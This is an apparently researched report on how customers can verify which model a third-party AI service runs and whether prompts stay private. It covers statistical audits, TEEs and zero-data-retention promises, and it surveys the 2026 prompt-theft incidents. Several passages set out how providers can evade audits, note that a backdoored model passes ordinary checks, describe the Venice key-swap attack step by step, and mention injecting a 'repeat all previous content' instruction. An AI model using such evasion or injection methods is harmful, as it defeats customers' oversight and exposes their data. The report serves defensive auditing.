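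The company behind the method, TokenRhythm, simulated audits of 200 requests in which a substitute model gave a tenth of the answers. The test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of advertised model, substitute and type of request. The hardest substitute to detect was the previous release of the advertised model. With long replies from the developer's own platform, the test caught it at most 7% of the time, even with 400 requests and a quarter of them substituted. Both releases have 27 billion weights, so a provider would save little computation by swapping them, but a customer who paid for the new model would not receive it.

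### When the provider can recognise the test

These calculations assume that the provider treats the auditor's requests like anyone else's. The probability that it substitutes another model on prompt x is ε(x). If ε(x) is zero for every test prompt, all the auditor's answers come from the advertised model, and collecting more of them provides no further evidence of cheating.

Many of the cheapest tests are easy for a provider to recognise, because ordinary customers don't ask for a random number 50 times. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, designed a test that sends five multiple-choice prompts 50 times each. They tried it on 16 models, with each one posing as every other. For the four advertised models whose costs they analysed, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time, and an audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents.

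Their method offers some protection if the provider recognises only part of the test. It computes a p-value pⱼ for each of the J prompts and combines them as

T = (1/J) Σⱼ tan[π(½ − pⱼ)].

A p-value of 0.5 adds nothing to this sum, while a p-value of 0.0001 adds about 3,183. Suppose the provider recognises four of the five prompts and answers them with the genuine model, giving each a p-value of 0.5, while the fifth has a p-value of 0.0001. T is then about 637, which corresponds to a combined p-value of 0.0005, so the provider still fails, though it would pass if it recognised all five prompts.

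Miao and colleagues can also estimate what share of requests a provider answers with a substitute model, but the estimate covers only the auditor's own requests and assumes that the share is the same for every prompt. They note that a provider might instead decide when to substitute based on the customer's service tier or how busy its servers are. An audit on a premium plan at a quiet hour is therefore weak evidence about which model serves a cheaper plan at peak hours.

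### Questions that look like ordinary traffic

In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) try to make the audit indistinguishable from normal use. They take prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and send each prompt to the service only once. The auditor needs the genuine model's weights to generate 100 replies to each prompt locally.

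Every reply gets a score based on how far down the genuine model's list of likely next tokens its tokens were. If the service's reply scores higher than 30 of the 100 local replies, its rank r is 0.30. When the two models are the same, r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the ranks from many prompts should be evenly spread. If the service's replies are often unusual for the genuine model, too many of the ranks will be close to 1. The test measures the unevenness as

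ω² = 1/(12n) + Σᵢ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎]²,

where n is the number of prompts and r₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest rank.

Zhu and colleagues compared this rank test with the equality test, giving each test 100 queries to the service. They varied the share of substituted requests from 0 to 100% and averaged each test's power over that range.

| Substitute | Rank test | Equality test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 9B at 4 bits | 39.2% | 21.4% |
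| Llama-3.2 3B at 4 bits | 64.2% | 62.5% |
| Mistral 7B at 4 bits | 58.6% | 50.0% |
| Gemma-2 9B at 8 bits | 4.9% | 4.3% |
| Llama-3.2 3B at 8 bits | 13.2% | 15.8% |
| Mistral 7B at 8 bits | 4.9% | 9.0% |

Both tests have a false-alarm rate of about 5% by design, so a power of 4.9% means the rank test detected nothing. The 8-bit results support Cai and colleagues' view that text tests miss subtle changes. The rank test's average power was much higher, at 86% to 90%, against a hidden system prompt that removed a model's safety limits. The test also detected further training on 500 examples before the model had completed one pass through them.

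Dilution still makes substitution harder to detect when the test uses ordinary-looking questions. Zhu and colleagues prove that the number of prompts needed is inversely proportional to the squared distance between the service's ranks and an even spread. Substituting on only a fraction ε of requests multiplies that distance by ε, so the number of prompts again grows with 1/ε².

The rank test may also yield less information per query. Zhang, Zhang and Qin compared an adapted version of it with their own classifier for random numbers and strings, on services that had replaced the whole model. The classifier's AUC was about 0.99 after one query, while the rank test's levelled off near 0.74. The adaptation may have weakened the rank test, but an auditor who avoids odd questions so that the provider won't recognize the audit will probably need more queries.

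Zhu and colleagues did not try the test on a provider that knows how it works. Such a provider could answer with the genuine model whenever it expected the substitute's reply to look unusual. But it couldn't tell which prompts came from an auditor, so it would have to make that prediction for every prompt. More customers would then get the genuine model, and cheating would be less profitable.

### Passing the audit with one model and serving another

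*Trust from afar*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, examines the general limits of testing a model by asking it questions. It measures how many questions an auditor needs to tell a trusted copy of GPT-2 from fine-tuned, compressed and backdoored variants, and from services that adapt to the test. The choice of questions mattered more than the type of change. One service that switched models passed a test of repeated tokens but failed the first challenge that mixed several kinds of question.

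A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. The backdoored model passed the check with every ordinary set of questions, but one question designed with the trigger in mind exposed it. An auditor who didn't know the trigger could have kept testing indefinitely without finding the backdoor.

GPT-2 is a small model from 2019, so the query counts may differ for current models. But the paper's main conclusion does not depend on the model's size. A provider can always use the genuine model for an audit and another one afterwards, and no statistical test can rule this out by itself. The paper proposes attaching a zero-knowledge proof to each response to show that it came from a model the provider had committed to.

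*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) gives the example of an insurance company that has passed an audit with a private model. The company publishes a commitment to the model, and each customer then receives a proof that the committed model produced their result. If only the auditor received proofs, the company could still switch models for its customers.

In the workflow that the paper describes, the company sees the audit data before it commits to a model, so it could choose one that does well on those particular questions. Proving a language model's answers also takes so much computation that, even with FlashProve, a provider is unlikely to prove every one.

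### Choosing the requests afterwards

Rechecking a random sample of customers' real requests is an easier way to keep the provider from recognizing a test, because it needs no test questions. The provider answers every request and commits to a record of its work before it learns which ones the checker will recompute, so it cannot treat those differently.

*There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a post on the forum LessWrong, builds a verification scheme on this order of events. The scheme is for two parties that don't trust each other's hardware. One party stores its records in full and gives the other commitments to them. The other party can later demand a random subset, which goes into a secure environment that both rely on. The environment releases only an agreed type of result, so the other party learns nothing else about the records.

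Dilution also weakens recomputation less than it weakens outside tests. If the provider substitutes the model on one request in five, a checker who can judge each request separately needs 8 requests, while the random-number test needs 2,400 answers from each side. Activation-DiFR can come close to judging each request separately for 4-bit weights, but Token-DiFR usually has to average its scores over many tokens. If those tokens come from many answers, and only a fraction ε of the answers came from the quantized model, the average shifts by ε times as much. The number of tokens needed then grows as 1/ε², just as in an outside test.

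A random sample can also miss cheating if the provider leaves some customers' requests out of the record, because the checker can never draw them. The LessWrong scheme includes network taps, which could give the checker an independent account of the traffic. Customers can protect themselves to some extent by saving their answers and checking that the provider's record includes them. If the record is complete, a cheating provider can't rely on recognising the requests that matter, and to pass it must either cheat very rarely or keep every change within the checker's tolerance.

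### Honest providers that fail

A test sensitive enough to detect quantization can also flag an honest provider that uses different hardware. Zhu and colleagues compared three genuine models on one type of GPU with the same models on another. The rank test flagged them in 5.8% to 9.4% of trials and the equality test in 8.4% to 14.2%, although both were supposed to have a 5% false-alarm rate.

Formatting can cause much larger errors. Hugging Face's service left out the space at the start of Mistral's replies, which shifted every later character by one place, so the equality test flagged the service in every trial. Restoring the space lowered the rate to 21%. An outdated prompt template, like those Cerebras and DeepInfra were using, can have a similar effect.

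Settings that providers choose in good faith are another cause:

- When TokenRhythm made no allowance for penalties on repeated words, its test flagged one model's own developer in 26.9% of audits with short replies. With the allowance, the rate was 3.5%.
- Another provider stated openly that it added its own system prompt. The same test flagged it in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% of those with long ones. *AgentProv* gives false alarms from system prompts as a reason to test agents by the tools they choose instead of by their text.
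- Miao and colleagues found that even minor changes in settings could make some models fail. They add that an outside test can't distinguish a substituted model from the right model with an undisclosed search tool.

Auditors can reduce false alarms by accepting more configurations as honest, but this also makes cheating easier. TokenRhythm generated replies from the genuine model under 16 to 19 acceptable configurations and set the threshold high enough for all of them to pass. Adding another configuration can raise that threshold but never lower it. When TokenRhythm gave the rank test and the equality test the same allowance, neither detected any substitution that affected one in ten requests in a 200-request audit. TokenRhythm adapted both tests and was promoting its own, so other researchers should repeat the comparison.

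TokenRhythm's test has a similar weakness. Its acceptable configurations include 4-bit weights. It flagged real 4-bit services in at most 1.3% of audits with short replies, so a customer who had paid for 16-bit weights would almost never have learned that the provider was using 4-bit ones.

An accusation of fraud therefore needs more evidence than one failed test. The auditor can ask the provider for its system prompt, template and precision, apply the same settings to the reference copy, and rerun the test. If the difference disappears, the settings explain it. If the provider publishes those details beforehand, the auditor can use a stricter threshold, because the test has to allow for only one configuration.

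## Who can read the prompt under each method?

Statistical checks can catch a provider that swaps models, but they don't show who reads the prompts. If an outside auditor runs the checks, the testing itself exposes only the auditor's own questions.

Rechecking can make privacy worse, because the checker reads the sampled requests and the provider must keep every prompt and answer until the checker has chosen which to read. Keeping them conflicts with zero data retention (ZDR), as do FlashProve's delayed proofs. At 3,000 checks a day on a service with a million daily requests, the checker would read about one request in 333, and the law firm's contract could be among them. An auditor who poses as a customer and rechecks only their own requests, as Guo and colleagues propose, exposes nobody else's text, but the provider may recognise the auditor's account.

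Of the methods described so far, only a trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to keep the machine's operator from reading the prompt. This works only if the software inside neither logs nor leaks the prompt and the encryption runs all the way from the user's device to the TEE. In November 2026, one of these conditions failed in real services.

### Two million baited prompts

A tester can put bait in a prompt to try to detect who has read it, since the answers can't show this. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes such a campaign by the industrial security company Dragos, where Moore is chief research officer. Between July and November, Dragos sent about two million prompts to AI services. Each contained a unique web link and fake credentials, such as a key to an empty account on Amazon's cloud service. Security researchers call such bait canary tokens. If anyone opened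 a link or tried a key, Dragos could tell which prompt it came from.

If somebody uses a canary key placed in a prompt, that is strong evidence that a person or program read the prompt. But a thief might store the text without trying the keys, so an unused key is only weak evidence that nobody read it.

The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that attackers had broken into three providers, the first in mid-July, and that none knew until the researchers told them. In the largest breach, the attacker stole every request the researchers sent during a few short periods in late October. These included requests the provider had rejected before a model ran, so the attacker was copying traffic at the point where it first arrived. If users had encrypted their prompts to a TEE further inside the system, an attacker at that point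 would have got only ciphertext. Real customers' requests passed through the same systems, and Dragos considers it almost certain that the attackers copied those too.

Some of the other findings didn't involve a break-in:

- Sellers on a marketplace offered models at the lowest prices, switched on request logging and collected the prompts. One of them, on a home connection in France, took passwords from two prompts and typed in login attempts by hand.
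- A gateway forwarded some of its traffic to that marketplace without telling its customers. It has since told Dragos that it stopped.
- A Chinese AI lab, which Dragos doesn't name, opened links from more than half of the baited prompts sent to its models. For requests marked "no data collection" or ZDR, the share was about two-thirds. Prompts sent to American companies that host the lab's models set off the same link-opening program.
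- Someone posted one of the secret links in a workplace chat 24 days after the researchers had sent the prompt. Dragos had disclosed only the link's first eight characters, so whoever posted it had access to a stored copy.

The thefts broke the guarantee that nobody else reads the prompt, and the chat message is evidence that somebody also kept a copy. No check of model identity would have detected either problem. For example, Together AI passed every test in the 2024 audit of Llama services, but in 2026 it published a notice about prompts that had leaked from requests in June and July.

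One of the campaign's lesser findings was that a seller was adding about 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt. An identity check could have detected this, because the added tokens can change the answers enough for a text test to flag the service.

### Zero data retention as a promise

OpenRouter announced its response on November 22. It says in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it removed three providers, withdrew ZDR eligibility from 125 endpoints and notified all potentially affected customers. It withdrew some of the endpoints only as a precaution, so the figure doesn't show how many had violated ZDR. The researchers found no breach of OpenRouter itself.

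OpenRouter is adapting Dragos's method for regular use and tracing network paths to find providers that forward requests to third parties. An endpoint must pass validation to regain eligibility for zero data retention (ZDR). As of December 1, OpenRouter had not named the three providers, according to the news digest *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). Miller, citing a post on X, says they were "apparently" AtlasCloud, GMICloud and Phala.

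The Chinese AI company MiniMax replied to OpenRouter's findings on November 24, in a statement summarised in the digest's Chinese edition, *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026). MiniMax said its security monitoring had extracted links from some forwarded requests, including ones that OpenRouter had marked ZDR. The system logged the links and automatically opened some of them. MiniMax turned it off on the affected routes and deleted the links. Apart from the opened links, the company found no sign in the requests it examined that prompts or answers had reached third parties. A company can therefore break a retention promise through a security tool unrelated to training models or selling data.

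Contracts have failed too. Kang reports that Notion, which makes note-taking software, disclosed that its supplier Fireworks AI had kept data despite agreeing by contract to zero data retention (ZDR).

Even if a provider honours the promise, it binds only that provider. Requests sent through a gateway often pass through more than one intermediary, each of which can read the full prompt and answer. Moore also wrote that a privacy flag doesn't help when an attacker is already inside.

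A TEE can let software enforce ZDR, so users don't have to rely only on the operator's promise. If the measured code never writes prompts outside the TEE, and the decryption key exists only inside it, the operator can keep only ciphertext. Miller says Phala uses TEEs partly for this reason, because they let the company offer evidence that it has followed its retention policy.

### A server in developer mode

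Phala nevertheless suffered one of the November incidents. According to Miller, who cites the company's incident report, the breached server was running in a developer bypass mode, so users didn't have the TEE's protection. The attacker also had to break into Phala's monitoring dashboard, which was outside the TEE. Steve Phillips, an open source developer, had already reported similar problems, in which Phala's production traffic passed through software left in a development bypass mode.

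The attacker could read customers' requests, so the privacy guarantee failed. Kang notes that the TEE hardware worked as designed, and Miller argues that a TEE would have stopped the attack if Phala had used it properly. A check of model identity would have found nothing wrong unless the attacker had also changed the model, which neither Kang nor Miller suggests.

A careful client might have noticed the problem beforehand, but only if the measurement included the bypass setting and the client knew which measurement to expect from a production server. In August, Bednar had audited a different service's route through a gateway that Phala operates and found that the gateway was running a development version of dstack, the TEE software that Phala uses. It isn't clear whether this was connected to the November breach, but the audit shows that auditors can sometimes detect development software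 from the attestation evidence.

### An attack through the serving software

An attacker got inside a TEE at NEAR AI by exploiting SGLang, the serving program, whose administrative routes had no password. The attacker then ran code on one inference server. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), published on November 9, says that the attacker could have observed requests, including those in confidential mode, as the server processed them on November 8.

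From that server, the attacker reached other parts of the company's infrastructure and took:

- account details for about 100 users, which included names, email addresses and, for some, plans and balances;
- chat history, settings and logs from 18 AI agents on an older system that did not run in a TEE.

The logs also exposed API keys belonging to two customers. NEAR AI found no sign that the attacker had opened conversations stored in its chat service or files uploaded to it. It fixed the flaw on all its inference servers, replaced credentials and contacted the users whose data the attacker was confirmed to have accessed.

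The company says, correctly, that confidential computing protects data from the operator and the host but not from a flaw in the software running inside the protected environment. The privacy guarantee therefore failed even though the hardware worked as designed.

This attack also threatened model identity more than the one at Phala did. Someone who can run code in the serving program might be able to replace the weights or rewrite the answers, although NEAR AI doesn't report that this happened. A check of start-up measurements would have missed such a change. An outside test could have detected it, but only if someone had tested that server during the attack and the change had affected enough answers. No test would have detected an attacker who only read requests.

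### A reply key outside the encryption

The flaw in Venice's service concerns the other condition, that encryption must protect the text all the way. Venice is a gateway that offers end-to-end encryption to TEEs run by other companies. The user's program encrypts the prompt to a key from the TEE's attestation report and sends its own public key, which the TEE uses to encrypt the answer. Miller describes the flaw, which the security researcher KTibow reported in November. The user's public key travels in an unencrypted header, and Venice's server rewrites that header on every request.

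An insider at Venice, or someone who broke into its servers, could therefore read an answer in four steps:

1. The attacker lets the encrypted prompt through but replaces the user's public key with their own.
2. The TEE decrypts the prompt, runs the model and encrypts the answer to the attacker's key.
3. The attacker decrypts and reads the answer.
4. The attacker encrypts the answer again with the user's real key and sends it on.

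The user would receive a normal answer from the right model. KTibow added that Venice or Phala could insert an instruction to repeat all previous content, which would reveal the user's side of the conversation as well.

Miller describes this as a vulnerability, not as an attack that took place. During such an attack, the hardware would still have worked correctly, because the TEE can't check whether the key in the header is the user's. An identity check on the answer would also have passed. Designers can prevent the attack by putting the user's public key inside the encrypted message, where the gateway can't replace it without losing the prompt. Four volunteer reviews of the same code since March, including one by Miller and two by Bednar, had missed the flaw.

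Bednar's audit found other limits in Venice's encrypted service. A gateway TEE operated by Phala decrypts the prompt and sends it to the next machine over a new protected connection. The gateway checks that machine's attestation, but on Venice's route a failed check doesn't stop the request. The measured settings allow error logs that could contain fragments of failed requests. Someone may also be able to add a key for remote administration, and the attestation doesn't show whether anyone has. The measurement doesn't cover the serving software or the weights, so the evidence about the model is weaker than the evidence about privacy.

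### Proofs that software keeps nothing

Human reviewers missed important flaws at both NEAR AI and Venice. Kang's group turned to formal proof because an approved program could return the right answer while writing the prompt to a log on the untrusted host. Tests can show that no such leak happened in particular runs, while formal verification can rule it out for every run that the proof's model of the program covers.

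The group's Verity system has to control the key-value cache to keep one customer's data out of the next customer's answer. A model uses this cache to store intermediate results for earlier tokens and avoid recomputing them. Software that reused this memory and read old entries could leak part of an earlier customer's prompt, even if every memory access was valid. Verity's proofs also show that an answer returns only through the encrypted channel of the client that requested it.

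Bastion proves that the compiled llama2.c program can't write to files, so a faulty compiler couldn't add a hidden log unnoticed. The program's only output goes to another program through a private channel called a pipe. The receiving program could still save the text, so it needs its own proof or review.

Neither system is close to the scale of a commercial service, as the models they cover have only 0.6 billion and 7 billion weights. SGLang is also far more complicated than llama2.c, because it has to batch many customers' requests, divide models between GPUs and accept administrative commands. The NEAR AI attacker got in through one of those commands, so the features that are hardest to verify may also be the ones that most need verifying. Users also rely on attestation to know that the verified program is the one running, so a forged report would defeat the proof too.

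### What leaks when everything works

The operator will still learn some things about the law firm's requests, even if the service has sound hardware, verified software and encryption that ends inside the TEE.

A company needs account data to bill its customers. Venice, for example, has to check each customer's API key and count the tokens they use, as Bednar explains. A gateway also needs the name of the requested model to route the request. These account records can be sensitive on their own, and the attacker took some records of this kind from NEAR AI.

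Encryption also hides a message's content but not its length, because ciphertext is about as long as the original text. If the firm sends 40,000 tokens and gets 200 back, an observer can guess that it asked a question about a long document. Many services stream their answers, sending each piece as soon as the model has written it. An observer can then see the size and timing of each piece, which may give clues about the words.

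Software can blur these patterns by padding messages to standard sizes and sending tokens in groups, but this uses more bandwidth and delays the answer. The bill still shows the token count, and the machine's operator can still watch the pattern of memory accesses.

Outside tools can also expose the prompt. If the model searches the web, the query has to leave the TEE, and the search company can read and keep it. In the canary campaign, the researchers sent a secret link in a single request to a large American provider's search service, and the provider was still visiting the link more than two months later.

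### Using privacy to check the model

Hiding the prompt can also make cheating harder, because a provider that can't read a request can't recognise a test in it. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, February 2026) uses this idea for a low-overhead check of the model's identity. The check works with any method that lets a provider run a model on text it can't read. These methods include TEEs, secure multi-party computation (several computers each hold a meaningless share of the data and compute the result together) and fully homomorphic encryption (computation runs directly on encrypted data).

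The user's program hides a few test tokens, called sentinels, at random places in the prompt:

1. It picks a short sequence of sentinels, usually three, from a public list. A trusted party has already computed the correct model's scores for every sequence on the list.
2. It sets the model's attention so that the sentinels and the real prompt can't influence each other. The answer therefore stays the same.
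3. The provider runs the model on everything without seeing which tokens are sentinels, and returns the scores for every position.
4. The program compares the scores at the sentinels with those on the list.

The comparison adds up the absolute differences between the two sets of scores. In tests on small Llama and Qwen models, rounding in honest runs produced a total of at most 10.9. One step of further training produced at least 471, 8-bit weights at least 3,499, and a different model from the same family at least 329,096. Pal and colleagues recommend a threshold of 15 to 20.

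A provider that tries to save money by running the model only on the sentinels has to guess where they are. For a prompt of N tokens and K sentinels, the chance of guessing correctly is

1 / C(N + K, K),

where C(N + K, K) is the number of ways to choose K positions out of N + K. With 100 tokens and three sentinels, that is about one in 177,000. However, a provider that skips just one position at random avoids all three sentinels 97% of the time. It saves only about 1% of the work, so it has little reason to try, but the check can't guarantee that the whole computation was correct.

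Three sentinels add about 3% to the computation for a 100-token prompt. The privacy method adds much more. The paper's fastest result comes from a related protocol that uses multi-party computation. It completed one pass of Llama-2-7B in about a fifteenth of the time taken by the best proof system it was compared with. The paper describes such proofs as thousands of times slower than ordinary inference, so this protocol would still be more than a hundred times slower. FlashProve has since greatly reduced the computation that proofs require, but it doesn't hide the prompt.

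The measured distances also come from ordinary GPU runs. Encrypted computation may round numbers differently and require a looser threshold. The sentinels might be most practical with a TEE, where keeping prompts private adds little overhead. There, they could detect swapped weights on a service like Venice's, whose attestation measurement doesn't cover the model.

### The four guarantees compared

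The table sets each method against the four guarantees. "None" means that the method gives no evidence, even when it works perfectly.

| Method | The advertised model answered | The computation was as specified | Nobody else read the text | Nobody kept a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZDR promise | None | None | None | The provider's word, which doesn't bind intermediaries or intruders |
| Outside test | Statistical evidence, if the reference is sound and the provider doesn't recognise the test | Some evidence, if the fault changes the answers | None | None |
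| Recomputation check | Strong evidence for a large sample, if the provider can't predict which requests the checker will choose | The same, within the tolerance for rounding | None, and the checker may read customers' requests | None, and the provider must keep records until the check |
| TEE with remote attestation | Yes, if the measurement fixes the weights and the chip's keys are secret | Yes, if the measured software also fixes the settings and checks the GPU | Yes, if encryption ends inside the TEE and the software has no exploitable flaw | Yes, if the measured software never writes the text outside |
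| TEE with formally verified software | Yes with Verity, if the attestation is genuine; Bastion gives no evidence | Yes with Verity, for one small model | Yes, if the proof covers every way out of the program | Yes, if the software that receives the output is also safe |
| Cryptographic proof of inference | Yes, if the commitment matches the advertised weights | Yes for an integer version of the model, though FlashProve leaves out random sampling | None | None, and the provider must keep the text until the proof is finished |
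| Hidden sentinels | Strong evidence, if the list of scores is correct and the provider can't find the sentinels | Partial, because skipping one token usually passes | Yes, if the privacy method holds | Yes, on the same condition, because the provider never has readable text |

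## How users should be told which guarantee applies

Each method provides different guarantees and fails in different ways, so users need to know which guarantees a service claims and what evidence it has for them. Most users will rely on a label in an app, an account setting or a documentation page. By late 2026 several services described their limits quite precisely, but often next to a label that was stronger than the evidence supported.

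### What services say now

Venice's *Privacy*, a documentation page, offers customers four modes on a scale of "Increasing privacy protection":

- Anonymous: "Identity obscured from provider"
- Private: "Zero data retention, contract-enforced"
- TEE: "Hardware-isolated inference"
- E2EE: "End-to-end encrypted to a verified TEE"

The page discloses that the provider can still read prompts in Anonymous mode, and that Private mode depends on a contract. The scale is less helpful because the modes protect different information from different parties. Anonymous mode hides the customer's identity from the provider, while E2EE mode hides the text from Venice, which still knows whose account sent it. Moving up the scale also adds no evidence about the weights, which Bednar found were outside the attested part of the encrypted service.

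A request in Venice's TEE mode "still reaches the Venice API as plaintext", according to the company's technical guide, but a customer who chose "Hardware-isolated inference" might assume that Venice couldn't read the prompt. The guide also tells developers to check that the server's reply contains "verified: true", but later warns them not to rely on that reply. The warning is right because the field is only Venice's own statement that a check succeeded.

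Users who see the term "end-to-end encrypted" expect what they get from messaging apps. In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, written for the digital rights group EFF, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) write that those apps assume a conversation is private to its participants. In an AI service, one of the ends is a server running software that most users have never examined.

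NanoGPT's *TEE Verification*, another gateway's guide, warns that "plaintext may still exist at gateway/proxy layers outside the enclave". But the sample program on the same page prints reassuring messages that its checks don't justify. It prints "Nonce successfully verified" after comparing its random number with a copy the server sent alongside the signed report, not with the number inside the report, so an old report would pass. It doesn't check Intel's signature, but gives the user the address of an outside website where they can paste the report. It also confirms that the server signed some text, but not that this text matches the answer the user received.

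OpenRouter has changed what its main privacy setting, *Zero Data Retention* (ZDR), means without changing its name. OpenRouter previously defined ZDR to mean that a provider "will not store your data for any period of time". It now defines ZDR as "no routine storage of prompts or responses after processing", with an exception for suspected child sexual abuse material. On self-serve accounts, the setting also allows Safety Retention endpoints by default, and these may store requests that nothing has flagged. Enterprise accounts exclude those endpoints by default. Yet OpenRouter tells customers in a help article that the setting will "ensure" that their prompts go only to providers that don't store them. Customers can also opt out of having providers train on their prompts, but OpenRouter says this choice "has no bearing on OpenRouter's own policies".

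AntSeed is clearer than most about model identity. In a post, it says attestation proves the environment, and that whether the advertised model is answering "is a different question, answered by different evidence", such as fingerprint tests and the seller's reputation. In the same post, it writes "A sealed compartment can't look", but its default check doesn't establish that prompts stay private, because it accepts any software, including software that copies them.

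Apple relies less on labels. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the user's device "will not send data to any PCC nodes" (the service's servers) whose certificates it can't validate. Users get this protection without reading anything. But in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) found that the device decides whether to use the cloud without telling the user, and has no setting that keeps every request local. In the version they tested, the device proofread text locally but used the cloud to summarise it.

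Marketing tends to claim more than documentation does. NEAR AI announced that Venice was now "Verifiably Private", but the November incidents showed that users can't easily verify that software has no flaws. Cohere's *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted* says attestation turns "trust us" into "verify it yourself", though at launch customers couldn't read the code they were verifying.

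### When requests pass through several companies

A label that names only the provider may leave out companies that handled the request before it reached the provider. A request may pass through several gateways, each of which can usually read it, change it and choose where to send it. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (Wang and Tian, 2026) cites a study of 428 such intermediaries, which found some that inserted malicious code into the model's instructions to outside tools, accessed bait credentials or, in one case, transferred funds out of a researcher's cryptocurrency wallet.

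A gateway may be unable to verify which provider handles its requests. Tangle's *Zero Data Retention (ZDR)* explains that independent operators report which provider they use, and that Tangle can't verify their reports. Tangle therefore skips these operators when a customer asks for ZDR. Other gateways could easily adopt this rule.

A gateway can also run inside a TEE and attest its own software. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway that runs only its text-handling code, 851 lines, inside a TEE and leaves accounts and billing outside. The user's software verifies the gateway before sending the prompt. The design added about 6 milliseconds to each request. It prevents the gateway's operator from reading or rewriting messages, but assumes that the provider is honest.

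Wang and Tian's design also lets the customer control the route. The customer's program sends the gateway a contract,

C = (R₀, R, F, k, h).

R is the set of acceptable routes, each specifying a provider, a model, an account and an internet address. R₀ contains the routes the gateway may try first, F lists the failures after which it may switch routes, k is the maximum number of attempts, and h is the hash of an agreed price list. The gateway signs its own policy, and the software in the TEE allows only what both documents permit.

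Suppose the law firm accepts provider A, and provider B only if A times out. If the gateway goes straight to B because B is cheaper, it breaks the contract even though B is on the list. After each answer, the TEE signs a record of every attempt, a hash of the full response and the expected charge:

charge = [λᵢ(nᵢ − n_c) + λ_c n_c + λₒnₒ] / 10⁶.

nᵢ, n_c and nₒ are the numbers of input, cached input and output tokens, and the λs are the prices per million tokens. At $0.50, $0.05 and $1.50 per million, a request with 40,000 input tokens, 10,000 of them cached, and 200 output tokens costs about 1.6 cents.

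The record shows where the gateway sent the request and which model it asked for. Because the provider is outside the TEE, the record doesn't show which model answered. The charge also depends on the provider's own token count. An accurate label would be one such as "verified route" rather than "verified model".

*AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes signed receipts that work on ordinary servers. Each trusted company that rewrites a request signs a statement linking the old version to the new one. The user's program can mark the receipt as required, and a service that can't supply one should then return an error. Without this option, someone could remove the receipt and the user would see a normal answer. A receipt shows who signed a statement, but not whether the statement is true. Guan states that the receipts don't prove which weights ran or that nobody added a hidden prompt.

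When something goes wrong, the customer also needs to know who is at fault. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a gateway that bills for one model but sends the request to a cheaper one. In the paper's system, the companies on both sides of each handover sign a record of it, and an auditor compares the records with the bill. If the auditor can't tell from the evidence whether the gateway or the provider was at fault, it names both. The system still needs a TEE or a cryptographic proof at the provider to confirm which model ran.

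### Is a plain label enough?

The cheapest option is for each provider to state plainly what it does. This works for any service and informs people who would never run a verification program. The statement can also cover promises that no chip can enforce, such as how long the company keeps billing records. Customers and regulators can then hold the company to what it wrote.

But nobody outside the company can tell whether a label is true, or notice when it stops being true. In *OpenRouter and AI supply chain (in)security*, Rašić (2026), a software developer, calls OpenRouter's ZDR flag "sort of a wish, not a hard rule". Rašić attributes the November leaks to providers that broke their promises, although attackers had broken into three of those providers, and concludes that customers must choose specific providers they can vouch for. This advice is sound for a company with a security team,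 but most people have no way to vouch for any provider.

### Software that refuses to send

AntSeed argues that users' own software should do the checking, because many services run attestation but verify it on their own servers, so users must still trust the service, which the hardware was supposed to make unnecessary. On AntSeed's network, the buyer's program verifies the seller's hardware before any payment. By default it only records the result, but the buyer can set an option that makes it refuse to send anything to a seller that fails. Apple's devices always refuse, which is better for non-experts because few of them would find the option.

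This approach requires developers to write and maintain verification software, and users lose some features. Venice's E2EE mode switches off web search, memory and summaries because these need readable text outside the TEE. Bednar found that coding agents worked in this mode for a few exchanges and then failed because the service couldn't encrypt the structured commands that agents send to tools.

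A more basic objection is that the company being checked often supplies the software that does the checking. Landau's *Web-based cryptography is always snake oil* argues that encryption can't protect users from whoever distributes the encryption program, since a malicious distributor could replace it. The argument is strongest for web pages, because a company can send altered code to one visitor for a single visit, and weaker for installed programs, because an altered version leaves a copy on the device that someone might examine. The argument still applies to Apple, which makes both the phone and the server software. Independent software such as Bednar's, which encrypts requests to Venice on the user's own machine, avoids the problem if the user has reason to trust its author.

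Users also need to understand why a request was refused. When Dittmar and colleagues made a device use expired access tokens, a dialog said only that the service was currently unavailable. This was an access problem, not a failed attestation, but a user who saw the same dialog during an attack might try a less private service.

### Outside auditors

Few users can review the measured code themselves, but one competent audit can serve every customer. Kerner says that once Cohere publishes its serving software, independent auditors will be able to confirm that it doesn't log or leak data. Outsiders can also vouch for hardware. Apple has an independent observer monitor the checks on its new servers. InfoQ (2026) reports that DigiCert, a company that issues security certificates, is providing attestation for Google's confidential computing so that customers don't have to rely on Google's verification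 alone.

The provider usually pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. If the provider doesn't pay, volunteers have to do the work. Miller knows of no private inference provider that pays people for reporting flaws in its software (a bug bounty).

Audits also go out of date. NEAR AI has released dozens of software images since July 2026, and a certificate for the first wouldn't have covered the later ones. Miller runs a dashboard that, according to Bednar, probes about twenty services every day and compares their evidence with their claims. Such a tool can detect changed software quickly, but people still have to find the flaws in the new software.

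A certification seal can mislead users if the certifier skips its checks. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission accused TRUSTe, a company that sold privacy seals to websites, of skipping more than 1,000 of the annual rechecks it had promised between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle. Visitors to those websites would have seen the same seal whether or not the recheck had taken place.

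### Marketplaces that test and delist

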